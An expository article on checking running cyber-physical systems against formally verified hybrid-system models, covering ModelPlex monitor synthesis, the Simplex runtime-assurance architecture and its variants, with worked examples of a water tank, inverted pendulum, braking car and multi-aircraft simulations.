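# Runtime detection of environments that depart from a formally verified model

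## What a safety proof about a model promises

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system can never do something its designers have ruled out. When software steers a physical machine, the proof has to cover the machine's surroundings as well as its code. Because a proof can only cover a description of the physical world, engineers write equations for how the machine moves and rules for what its controller may do. A *verified model* is a description of this kind for which somebody has proved a safety property. A *departure* is observed behaviour that the verified model cannot produce. Runtime detection of departures means comparing the running system with its verified model on every cycle and switching to a verified *fallback controller* when the two disagree.

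Engineers call such machines cyber-physical systems. Their models are hybrid systems, which combine a computer's stepwise decisions with continuous physical motion. Researchers have used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, to verify ground robots, railway control and the airborne collision avoidance system ACAS X (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*).

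### A water tank as a hybrid program

A water tank is enough to show all the parts. This example comes from *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016), a method for checking running systems against verified models. The tank contains x litres and can hold at most m. Every so often, a controller measures the level and sets a flow f in litres per second, positive for filling and negative for draining. The flow stays constant until the controller runs again, at most ε seconds later. The *plant* is the part of the model that describes how the physical world responds to the controller.

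A *hybrid program*, written α, expresses one cycle of this as a control step, ctrl, followed by the plant:

```
ctrl   =  f := *;  ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)
plant  =  t := 0;  { t′ = 1, x′ = f  &  t ≤ ε ∧ x ≥ 0 }
α      =  ctrl; plant
```

The semicolons separate steps that run in order. The assignment `f := *` gives f any real number, and the test after the question mark discards every run in which f is outside the stated range, so together they pick some flow in that range. A stopwatch t then starts from zero. Inside the braces, the level changes at rate f and the stopwatch at rate 1 for any length of time, including none, provided the conditions after the `&` hold throughout: the level is not negative and no more than ε seconds have passed. The program α* repeats this cycle any number of times.

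The drain's capacity, 1 litre per second, sets the lower limit on f. The upper limit keeps the tank from overflowing. Suppose m is 10 litres, ε is 2 seconds and the tank currently contains 9 litres. The upper limit is then (10 − 9)/2 = 0.5 litres per second, and at that rate the tank contains exactly 10 litres after two seconds.

The program leaves the filling strategy open, so a single proof covers both a controller that always fills at the limit and one that fills at half the limit. Leaving choices open also keeps models to a workable size. According to Platzer, writing out every decision of ACAS X explicitly would have produced a hybrid program with about half a trillion cases.

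### The safety statement and how one proves it

*Differential dynamic logic*, or dL, is the logic in which KeYmaera X works. It has two ways of talking about a program's runs. The formula [α]P is true in a state if P holds after every run of α that starts there. The formula ⟨α⟩P is true if P holds after at least one run. For the tank, the safety statement is

```
0 ≤ x ≤ m  ∧  ε > 0   →   [α*] (0 ≤ x ≤ m)
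```

This means that if the tank starts between empty and full, it stays there for any number of cycles, whichever permitted flow the controller picks in each cycle and however early within the ε seconds the cycle ends. Replacing the square brackets with angle brackets gives a much weaker claim. The formula ⟨α*⟩(x = m) means only that some sequence of permitted choices fills the tank to the brim. Safety requires a claim about every run, but the "some run" form is useful for monitoring, which checks whether at least one run of the model explains what just happened.

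Since α* has infinitely many runs, the proof goes by induction and needs an *invariant*, a condition that every run of the model preserves. Mitsch and Platzer list three things to prove about it: it holds at the start, one pass through α preserves it, and it implies the safety condition. In the tank, the safety condition 0 ≤ x ≤ m is itself an invariant. After t seconds the level is x + ft. If f is positive, this is at most x + (m − x) = m, because t never exceeds ε. If f is negative, the level only falls. The lower bound, x ≥ 0, holds because the plant has no runs with a negative amount of water.

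The invariant often has to be stricter than the safety condition. Platzer's example is a ball released at rest from height H, which should never bounce above H. "The height is at most H" cannot be the invariant, because a ball moving up fast from just below H satisfies it but violates it a moment later. Adding the equation 2gx = 2gH − v², which relates the ball's speed v to its height x under gravity g, excludes such states.

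A state is a value for every variable, and a *transition* is a pair of states, one before and one after a single control cycle. The hybrid program α amounts to a set of permitted transitions. With the numbers above, the set includes going from 9 litres to 10 in two seconds at a flow of 0.5, but excludes going from 9 to 10.5 at any flow.

### How the proof can fail to apply

The proof is about α*, a mathematical object. Platzer points out that renaming `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` and proving it does not make any car safer. To keep the notation short, the model in that file leaves out the speed a ball loses when it bounces, so a check of a real ball against the model fails.

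The proof transfers to the real system only if the model allows every real transition. Mitsch and Platzer write the real system as γ and require that α* can reach every state γ can reach. Researchers call this kind of formal relation between model and system a conformance relation, and *Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys such relations. The requirement applies in only one direction, so the real controller may do less than the model permits, by filling more cautiously or by running more often than every ε seconds, but it may not run less often. Nobody has a complete description of γ, so the requirement can't be proved in advance, which is why individual runs are checked as they happen.

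Mitsch and Platzer list several sources of deviation from the model: faults, uncertain sensors, disturbed actuators, simplified physics and overly strong assumptions about other agents. Late control cycles are another. Any of these can make the tank overflow. In the table below, the tank holds up to 10 litres, the gauge reads 9 litres, the controller orders the permitted 0.5 litres per second, and the next cycle is due in two seconds.

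| Source of the departure | What happens | Level at the next cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The gauge reads 9 litres but the tank holds 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Actuators | The inlet valve sticks and lets in 1 litre per second | 11 |
| Timing | The controller runs again after 3 seconds instead of 2 | 10.5 |
| Simplified physics | The order assumes 1 litre per second in and 0.5 out, but the drain depends on water pressure and carries only 0.4 | 10.2 |
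| Other agents | Somebody empties a two-litre bucket into the tank | 12 |

The controller follows its rule in all of these rows, given the reading it has, so an audit of the control software alone would find nothing wrong.

A departure from the model need not be dangerous. When a real tank is empty and its drain is open, the level stays at zero. In the model, a flow of −1 would push the level below zero, so the cycle cannot last any time. Two seconds of sitting empty with f = −1 therefore match no single cycle of α, even though nothing bad has happened.

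Engineers can write foreseeable errors into the model. Mitsch and Platzer do this for the tank with three numbers: the gauge may be off by up to u litres, the actual flow may exceed the order by a factor of up to d, and the controller's clock may run slow by up to a fraction c. With a gauge reading of xₛ, the permitted inflow becomes

```
f  ≤  (1 − c) · (m − xₛ − u) / (d · ε)
```

For a reading of 9 litres with u = 0.5, d = 1.2 and c = 0.1, the limit falls from 0.5 to about 0.19 litres per second. In the worst case this model allows, the tank actually holds 9.5 litres, takes in 0.225 litres per second and waits 2.22 seconds for the next cycle, which brings it to exactly 10. The factor d is an example of a *disturbance bound*, the largest deviation from the plant's equations that a proof or a monitor allows for. The gauge error and the weak drain in the table now fall within the model, but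 the stuck valve, the three-second delay and the bucket are still departures. A generous bound makes the tank slow to fill, and a tight one triggers the fallback on ordinary noise, so the value of the proof depends on how well someone chooses the bound.

This gap affects current software. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) examines the part of the open-source driving platform Autoware that steers a car along a planned path. A faithful hybrid program of this controller contains trigonometric functions, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult, and a speed controller that Ishii left as a black box. Ishii therefore proved safety for a simpler model, in which the controller picks any curvature and acceleration within limits, and then checked how closely recordings of simulated drives stayed within that model. The simulated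 vehicles reached their targets to within roughly 0.2–0.4 metres in position and 0.8 metres per second in speed. These results measure fit after the fact on a single simulated driving task, and do not establish that the next drive will fit the model.

### What to check while the system runs

Platzer, in *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation*, a set of lecture slides, goes through the parts of a safety statement A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S and asks what a monitor could do about each. The starting condition A is easy to check if one can measure it, and if it fails the system stays off. A monitor can compare each control decision with ctrl and override it. Physics has no source code, so for the plant one can only observe and compare. The safety condition S is the tempting one, because it is what everybody cares about, and it is the wrong one. By the time a monitor finds x > m, the water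 is on the floor. (Monitoring also cannot help if S was the wrong property to prove. If the tank feeds a boiler that needs at least 2 litres, a proof of 0 ≤ x ≤ m is beside the point.)

Mitsch and Platzer also reject checking the invariant, although an invariant can be stricter than the safety condition and so give earlier warning. Once the system violates the invariant, the proof no longer covers what the controller does next, because the induction step assumes that the invariant holds. In the tank example, the invariant and the safety condition are the same, so checking the invariant gives no earlier warning. Moreover, the invariant is a property of α, and a real tank can satisfy it for a long time while behaving quite unlike α.

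Suppose an unmodelled pipe leaks 0.5 litres per second into the tank, and the controller orders an inflow of 0.5 litres per second in every two-second cycle. Every order is within its limit, but the level rises from 5 litres to 7, 9 and then 11. A monitor of the safety condition, or of the invariant, does not fire until the level reaches 11. A monitor of fit to the model fires after the first cycle, because the equation x′ = f predicts 6 litres and the gauge reads 7. At that point, the tank has 3 litres of room left, and draining at full capacity still outpaces the leak.

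This check can also come too late. If the leak starts only when the tank already holds 9 litres, the first transition that doesn't fit the model is the one that overflows the tank. Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a check that looks one cycle ahead. It works only under a disturbance bound, because no monitor can guarantee anything if reality may be arbitrarily far from the model between two measurements. *Runtime enforcement* also looks ahead. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes a monitor that computes at run time which states the system could reach and suppresses, delays or inserts events to keep it safe. These forecasts also come from equations, so they will be wrong if the equations describe the leak incorrectly.

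Checking fit to a model differs from statistical novelty detection, though the two are easily confused. A novelty detector learns from past data what is usual and flags observations that look improbable. A model check tests whether the model allows an observation, regardless of how often it has occurred. If the tank has never been more than half full in a year of logs, a level of 9 litres is novel, but a transition from 9 to 10 at a flow of 0.5 fits the model and the proof covers it. A novelty detector can also make the opposite, worse error of missing a real fault. If the leak was there from the first day of logging, the detector has learned it as normal, while the model check fails on every cycle. However, the check cannot directly detect changes in anything the model omits. The model omits water temperature, which is harmless as long as temperature has no effect on the level. If a pipe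 freezes, the monitor can detect it only through the flow and the level.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists assumptions, invariants, uncertainty bounds and operating conditions as things a monitor may be able to check, but cautions that not every verified property is directly observable at run time. For example, a monitor cannot confirm that a tank never overflows, because that claim covers all future cycles and the monitor observes one cycle at a time.

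All of this applies whether a controller is written by hand or learned. In reinforcement learning, a program repeatedly picks actions, observes the outcomes and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that turned out well. A shield is a component between such a program and the actuators that blocks actions not proved safe. Those proofs are also about a model. If the gauge reads 9 litres, a shield built on the simple tank model allows an inflow of 0.5 litres per second, even if the tank actually holds 9.5 litres.

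## The Simplex architecture: switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture lets engineers run unverified control software, provided that a verified controller can take over in time. A *high-performance controller* runs the machine in normal operation and can be any software, such as a new release or a neural network. The verified fallback controller is simpler. A *decision module* reads the machine's state on every cycle and selects which controller acts.

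Simplex was originally meant for upgrading control software while the machine it controls keeps running, as Seto, Krogh and colleagues describe in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998). The same four researchers demonstrated the idea on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998). One of them, Lui Sha, argued for the approach more broadly in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001). Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral thesis Sha supervised, describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the older 747.

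*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the safety argument holds only if the fallback and the decision module both execute in every control cycle, so an operating system crash that stops either one removes the protection. Some designs therefore isolate the unverified software from the safety-critical parts, even when both run on the same computer.

### An inverted pendulum and its recoverable region

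The standard laboratory example is an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged at its lower end that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. A decision module that waits until the pole has nearly fallen will switch too late, because the pole has momentum and the motor has limited strength. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) therefore distinguishes between admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint and operating limit, and recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. A pole that leans slightly but is falling fast can be admissible without being recoverable.

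The recoverable region depends on the fallback and the equations of motion. Near the upright position, in units that make the constants equal to 1, the pole's angle θ from the vertical follows θ″ = θ − u, where u is the motor's push. Without a push, the pole falls faster the further it leans. Suppose the fallback pushes with u = 2θ + 2ω, where ω is the angular speed. The pole then follows θ″ = −θ − 2ω and settles upright. Suppose also that the motor can push no harder than 0.8 and the pole must not lean more than 0.3 radians (about 17 degrees).

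A *Lyapunov function* is a quantity, much like energy, that is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every run. For a linear system x′ = Ax, engineers usually look for one of the form V = xᵀPx. They choose a positive definite matrix Q and solve AᵀP + PA = −Q for P. With Q as the identity matrix, the pendulum gives

```
V(θ, ω)  =  1.5θ² + θω + 0.5ω²
V′       =  −(θ² + ω²)
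```

Since V never increases while the fallback is in control, a pole that starts with V ≤ c keeps V ≤ c. The states with V ≤ c form an ellipse, and the best c is the largest one that keeps the angle and the push within their limits. Within the ellipse, the angle reaches at most √c and the push at most √(8c). The angle limit allows c up to 0.09 and the motor limit allows c up to 0.08, so the recoverable region is V ≤ 0.08.

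If a pole is at rest and leaning at 0.2 radians, V is 0.06 and the fallback can catch it. If the pole is at the same angle but swinging back towards the vertical at a speed of 0.2, V is 0.04. If it is falling outwards at that speed, V is 0.12, and the decision module should already have switched to the fallback.

The angle limit matters because a controller can be stable without being safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) makes this point about mobile robots. A robot that is certain to return to its path eventually may still hit an obstacle on the way, so the region has to exclude states whose recovery passes through one.

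The decision module also needs a margin because it runs only once per cycle. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a common rule in which the module shrinks the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one timestep, and switches to the verified controller as soon as the state leaves the smaller region.

Engineers still use this scheme with learned controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies it to a Furuta pendulum, a pole on the end of a rotating arm, with a deep-learning controller in the high-performance role. The true recoverable region is usually unknown, so engineers estimate a region inside it and place a smaller safe region inside the estimate. The switching rule depends only on the fallback, so they can retrain the network without recomputing anything.

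### From ellipses to reachability

The ellipse is a cautious estimate. It excludes the state where the pole leans at 0.2 and is falling outwards at 0.2, although the fallback succeeds from there. Solving the equations gives θ = (0.2 + 0.4t)e^(−t). The angle peaks at 0.24 radians, the push starts at 0.8 and only decreases, and the pole enters the ellipse after about 0.65 time units. A decision module that relies on the ellipse alone would take control away from the high-performance controller unnecessarily.

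*Reachability analysis* does this kind of calculation for whole sets of states. It computes every state the system could reach under the fallback, for every disturbance the model allows, and checks that all of them are admissible and that the system ends up somewhere already known to be safe. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes several ways to use this in Simplex. Some methods compute the region in advance, and another supplements the Lyapunov ellipse with a reachability computation at run time. On an inverted pendulum with a limited motor, such a combination more than doubled the verifiable region.

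The extra coverage takes more computing time, and reachability analysis can be overly conservative in its own way. The set of states that a nonlinear system can reach is usually curved, so a program that encloses it in simple shapes such as boxes adds a little unreachable space at every step. Over a long prediction, the enclosure can grow so large that it touches an obstacle the real system would miss by a wide margin.

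*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to train the decision logic, with a reward that includes both performance and safety. This may reduce unnecessary switches, but a learned decision rule needs its own verification before it can support the kind of guarantee Simplex was designed to give.

### A car, a wall and a wet road

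For a car approaching a wall, the recoverable region has a simple formula. Let v be the car's speed and b the deceleration of its brakes. If the fallback is to brake as hard as possible, the car stops within v²/(2b). The decision module runs every ε seconds, and in the worst case the car's own controller accelerates at its maximum rate A until the next check. During that time the car covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Aε. Adding the stopping distance from the higher speed gives the condition under which the car may keep its own controller for another cycle:

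```
distance  ≥  v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) · (Aε²/2 + εv)
```

For v = 10 metres per second, b = 5, A = 2 and ε = 0.1, the required distance is about 11.4 metres. Suppose the decision module finds the wall 11.5 metres away. The car keeps its own controller, which accelerates as hard as it can. At the next check the wall is 10.49 metres away, the speed is 10.2 metres per second, and the module switches to braking. The car stops after another 10.40 metres, nine centimetres from the wall.

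If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only b = 4, stopping from 10 metres per second takes 12.5 metres. The car was therefore already too close when it passed the module's safety check at 11.5 metres, and it hits the wall at about 4.5 metres per second.

The decision module does not detect the problem at any point. Its readings of speed and distance are correct, and b is a constant in its formula. The measurements do contain the evidence. In the first 0.1 seconds of braking, the car loses 0.4 metres per second instead of 0.5, and any earlier hard stop on the same road would have shown the same shortfall while there was still room. However, a standard Simplex decision module checks whether the state is in a region. It does not check whether the state changed in the way the model predicts, which takes a monitor for the plant as well. (It also takes the measured state at face value, which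 is a further problem when the state comes from a camera.)

The controller can be designed for the worst road, but the car would then brake for walls that pose no danger on better roads. With b = 4 in the formula, the required distance rises from 11.4 to 14.0 metres. With b = 1, as on ice, it rises to 53 metres.

Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that Simplex deals well with software failures, but that a physical failure can change the system's dynamics, and the original design may not work for the changed system. They designed the RSimplex architecture to handle software and physical failures that occur together.

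### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019) note in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* that the unverified controller can also be a human operator, since nobody can verify in advance what a human will do. The US Air Force has used a system of this type, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16 fighters since 2014. It protects pilots who have lost consciousness or lost track of where the ground is.

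Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began at that moment. The recovery rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. The system compares this path with a stored digital terrain map and takes over when the path is about to come too close to the ground. It waits until nearly the last moment because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that interrupted them. After the recovery, the pilot regains control. By public tallies from the early 2020s, Auto GCAS had saved about ten aircraft.

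Each takeover relies on an accurate terrain map and an accurate model of how the aircraft responds. The prediction ignores any obstacle missing from the map. If damage or an unusual load makes the aircraft climb more slowly than the stored model allows, the recovery starts too late, for the same reason as on the wet road. Unlike with the pendulum and the car, confidence in Auto GCAS's recovery manoeuvre comes largely from simulation and flight testing rather than a formal proof.

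For civil aviation, the standards body ASTM International has published F3269, a standard practice for limiting the behaviour of aircraft functions that are too complex to certify by conventional means. Developers surround the complex function with a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. They must assure these parts to the level that the aircraft's safety requires, but can assure the complex function less thoroughly. As in Simplex, the safety case depends on the recovery functions and the conditions under which they work.

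### Black-Box Simplex: checking plans as they are made

Engineers often cannot verify a fallback controller, because the machine's motion is too complicated or because the best available fallback is a neural network or an optimiser. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement for a verified fallback. It leaves both controllers unverified and has the decision module check a concrete plan on every cycle.

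The high-performance controller proposes a single command. The fallback controller extends it into a sequence of commands, such as "accelerate for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill". The decision module simulates the sequence and, if the model includes disturbances, computes all the states they could lead to. The module accepts the sequence only if every state is admissible and the system remains safe when the last command repeats forever. If it accepts the sequence, it stores it in place of the previous one. Otherwise it keeps the previous one. The module then sends the first command of the stored sequence to the machine and deletes that command from memory.

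The safety theorem follows by induction. If the system starts with a safe plan in memory, and the decision module only replaces a safe plan with another safe plan, the system always has a safe plan to follow. This holds whatever the two controllers output, even if they output nothing. If checking a new plan takes too long, the module abandons the check and continues with the stored plan.

A decision module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one, which they call transparency. They prove that the high-performance controller keeps full control if all its commands are recoverable, if the fallback finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and if the decision module accepts every safe plan.

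Abate and colleagues had proposed a related design two years earlier. Their high-performance controller may leave the fallback's verified region if it can first produce a sequence of inputs that leads back to it. Once it fails to produce one, the system follows the last stored sequence back to that region and the fallback keeps control permanently. Black-Box Simplex, by contrast, returns control to the high-performance controller as soon as a new plan passes the check.

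Mehmood and colleagues tested their architecture in simulation. In one test, twelve robots started on a circle and crossed to the opposite side. The decision module rejected a proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived while staying at least 1.724 units apart, above the required minimum of 1.7. In a seven-robot scenario, the module's check also accounted for sensor errors and disturbances, and took about 1.5 to 2 milliseconds on a laptop.

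The other test used a detailed flight model of the F-16 but did not involve Auto GCAS. Groups of aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The fallback was a set of neural networks that approximate ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. The researchers extended this fallback from two aircraft to many. They compared the networks alone with the same networks inside Black-Box Simplex, requiring aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

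| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three and fifteen aircraft, the check prevented dangerous encounters that the networks had allowed. With four, the networks were safe but sent the aircraft on unnecessarily wide detours, and Black-Box Simplex let them fly much straighter. The half-foot clearance in the fifteen-aircraft result is enough when the simulated aircraft and the decision module use the same equations, but real aircraft would need a much larger margin. The chosen separation of 1,500 feet already includes such a margin, since the usual threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet.

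Computing time also limits the method. The simulation runs about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, and the system chooses new commands every two seconds. A single processor simulating fifteen aircraft in turn could cover only about seven seconds of flight for each between commands, while an aircraft needs nearly a minute just to reach the centre of the circle. A practical version would have to simulate the aircraft in parallel or use a faster model.

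Mehmood and colleagues state that Black-Box Simplex needs an accurate system model, and consider this acceptable because traditional control theory needs one too. This is a fair defence when the method is compared with traditional Simplex. Checking online removes the need to trust the fallback controller, but the check still relies on the plant model. On the wet road, Black-Box Simplex would therefore simulate braking at b = 5, accept the plan and hit the wall, as the simpler design would.

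### Checking a learned certificate online

Other work still precomputes the safe region but uses a neural network to learn it. The network represents a *barrier function*, which assigns a number B to every state. B must be at least zero in all starting states and negative in all unsafe ones. Wherever B is at least zero, it must also satisfy B′ + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary of the region, where B = 0, this condition becomes B′ ≥ 0, so B cannot become negative.

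A learned barrier function may violate these conditions somewhere, and checking it everywhere is slow. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) first tried to verify several networks in advance for a satellite approaching another satellite. Verification took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, it had produced no answer after two hours.

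The alternative is to check the barrier function only where the satellite is about to go, which can require far fewer points. The satellite's state has six dimensions, three for position and three for velocity, so a grid with 100 points per dimension has a trillion points, while a path through the same space needs only about 100. At each step, the monitor computes a cone that contains every state the satellite could reach within a fixed time. If the cone touches the unsafe set, the monitor finds the nearby boundary of the barrier function and checks the conditions there. The network is piecewise linear, so each piece can be checked with a small set of linear inequalities. If a piece fails, the monitor triggers the fallback.

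Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict is reliable if the cone contains the satellite's path, the verifier is correct, and each check finishes before the next observation arrives. In their experiments, checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, within the satellite's control interval of 100 milliseconds.

The monitor checked 323 simulated approaches using the eight-layer network, for which static verification had been inconclusive. It found violations in 5 of them when looking 40 steps (four seconds) ahead, and in 164 when looking 200 steps ahead. A flawed certificate can therefore be good enough for most short stretches of flight. Some of the additional warnings may be unnecessary, because a longer prediction produces a wider cone, and a violation anywhere in the cone counts even if the satellite would never have gone there. But a short prediction may leave the fallback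 too little time to act.

The monitor detects errors in the certificate, not departures from the model. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that it could help when the model is inaccurate, but they note that it still uses the system model for its predictions. If an unmodelled force pushes the satellite outside the cone, the theorem no longer applies, and the algorithm never compares the satellite's new position with the previous cone.

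### Recoverable regions that depend on context

The simplest recoverable regions must hold in all conditions the designers considered, so they are small. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) compute many regions in advance and combine them during operation. Their example is a delivery robot that must stay within one metre of a planned path. The fallback's ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends and in which direction.

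Jäger and colleagues first find an ellipse from which the fallback is stable for every curvature in the allowed range. They then divide the curvatures into narrow bins and, for each bin, use reachability analysis to find all the small cells of states from which the robot returns to the ellipse without leaving the one-metre corridor. This takes about 100 minutes on a laptop for each fallback controller. While driving, the robot estimates which curvatures lie ahead and uses only the states that are recoverable for all of them. This gives a larger region than requiring recovery for every allowed curvature.

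The design also includes a slow fallback, which runs at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, and a fast one, which runs at 1.5 metres per second and recovers more quickly. The high-performance controller keeps control as long as at least one fallback could bring the robot back to safety. During a recovery, the slow fallback can hand over to the fast one once the robot is back within the fast one's region.

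The researchers tested this in three settings of increasing realism, with deliberate faults such as reversed steering commands. In the first, the simulated robot followed the same equations as the proof. Checking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, as the theory predicts, and the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from the path in 4,000 runs. The second setting was Gazebo, a robotics simulator, with wheel slip and sensor noise, and the third was the physical robot. The one-step check failed badly in both. The table gives the largest deviation from circular paths.

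| Prediction | Gazebo | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 steps (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 steps (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 steps (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

As in the wet-road problem, the physical robot departs from the verified model, which assumes that the robot reaches the commanded speed and turning rate immediately and that its wheels do not slip. The robot needs more time and space to recover than the model predicts, so a switch at the edge of the computed region comes too late. Looking further ahead makes the switch happen earlier, which compensates for the error without correcting the model.

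Jäger and colleagues then let a neural network trained on recordings of a human driver drive the robot along an urban test track. They set the prediction to 12 steps, although only 15 had kept the robot within its limit in every circular test. In three runs, the largest deviation was 0.41 metres, and the fallback took over briefly about once per run. The decision module was fast enough for this hardware, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most in a control period of 50 milliseconds.

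The method also relies on a correct estimate of the curvature ahead. Averaging over many points of the path filters out noise but can miss a sharp bend, in which case the robot uses a region that is too large. Averaging over fewer points detects the bend but causes false alarms.

The longer prediction is a safety margin that the researchers tuned by experiment, so the proof no longer covers it. Jäger and colleagues propose to include wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits in the offline verification, which would replace the tuned value with a proved one. Until then, 15 steps is a value for this robot on the surfaces where they drove it. A more slippery surface could require more steps, and the decision module cannot detect this.

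## A water tank: deriving monitors from a safety proof

On the wet road, the speed readings showed that the brakes were weaker than the model assumed, but no part of the Simplex design compared those readings with the model's prediction. ModelPlex, which Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, adds this comparison. In the accompanying talk, they described it as "Simplex for Models".

ModelPlex starts from a hybrid program with a finished safety proof and produces arithmetic formulas that a computer can evaluate in every control cycle. It derives them inside the theorem prover, so each formula comes with a proof that its checks are sufficient. An engineer could write such formulas by hand after reading the model, and for a water tank would probably get them nearly right, but they would not come with this proof.

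### From possible runs to an arithmetic formula

A monitor compares two measured states, one from before a control cycle and one from after it. For the tank, let x, f and t be the level, the flow and the stopwatch reading before the cycle, and let x⁺, f⁺ and t⁺ be the same quantities after it. The monitor has to determine whether the model can turn the old state into the new one, which means that at least one run of α* connects them. In dL, this is a statement with angle brackets:

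```
⟨α*⟩ (x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)
```

The program α* starts from the old values and changes x, f and t. The formula is true if some run ends with all three equal to the new measurements. Its shorter form is ⟨α*⟩(x = x⁺), where x now stands for every variable the model changes.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that this formula is true for a pair of states exactly when the pair is a transition of α*. The formula would be a perfect monitor if a computer could evaluate it in time. But it contains a loop of unlimited length, a free choice among all real numbers and a differential equation, so evaluating it directly would mean searching through possible runs while the tank fills.

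ModelPlex therefore looks for a formula in plain arithmetic that implies the original. Whenever the arithmetic formula is true, a suitable run exists. The formula may be false even when a run exists, which causes a false alarm, the safer kind of error.

In the tank derivation below, ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for all", and `goal` abbreviates the condition in brackets above. Each line implies the line before it.

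```
start               ⟨(ctrl; plant)*⟩ goal

drop the loop       ⟨ctrl; plant⟩ goal

choice and test     ∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  ⟨plant⟩ goal )

solve the equation  ∃f ( −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε
                         ∧ ∃T ≥ 0 ( x + fT = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ T = t⁺
                         ∧ ∀s from 0 to T: (x + fs ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε) ) )

insert f⁺ and t⁺    −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  t⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
                         ∧ ∀s from 0 to t⁺: (x + f⁺s ≥ 0 ∧ s ≤ ε)

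eliminate ∀s        −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε  ∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺
                         ∧ x ≥ 0  ∧  x + f⁺t⁺ ≥ 0  ∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

*Dropping the loop* is sound because a single cycle is one of the runs that α* allows, but it is the only step here that makes the monitor stricter than the model. Suppose an empty tank fills at 0.1 litres per second for one two-second cycle and at 0.2 for the next, reaching 0.6 litres. A monitor that missed the middle measurement would receive a flow of 0.2 and a stopwatch reading of 2, calculate a level of 0.4 litres and raise a false alarm, even though two cycles of α can produce the measured level.

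*The choice and the test* each have an axiom that turns them into ordinary logic. The assignment `f := *` becomes "there is a flow f", and the test becomes a condition on that flow. *Solving the equation* gives the level after T seconds as x + fT, and the prover checks that this is a solution. The plant's side conditions must hold throughout the T seconds, so the formula includes a "for all".

The prover replaces the unknown f and T with f⁺ and t⁺, because `goal` requires the final flow and the duration to have those values. It removes the remaining "for all" by *quantifier elimination*, an algorithm that finds an equivalent formula without quantifiers. Here the level changes linearly, so it stays at or above zero throughout the cycle if it is at or above zero at both ends.

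Quantifier elimination takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, so ModelPlex does it offline, before the tank runs. Evaluating the finished formula on measured numbers takes time proportional to the formula's length. Floating-point rounding errors can make a false comparison come out true, so Mitsch and Platzer replace each number with a small interval that contains it and accept a comparison only if it holds for the whole interval.

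The derivation deliberately starts from a claim that cannot be proved, namely that the model explains every conceivable pair of measurements. The prover simplifies this claim until only arithmetic is left, discards whatever is always true (here f⁺ = f⁺ and t⁺ = t⁺) and keeps the rest as the monitor. When the measurements in a cycle satisfy the monitor, they complete the proof for that cycle only.

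If a model contains alternatives, its monitor does too. In Mitsch and Platzer's example, an aircraft may climb or descend. The synthesis produces one formula for each manoeuvre and joins them with "or", because either manoeuvre could have led to the new state.

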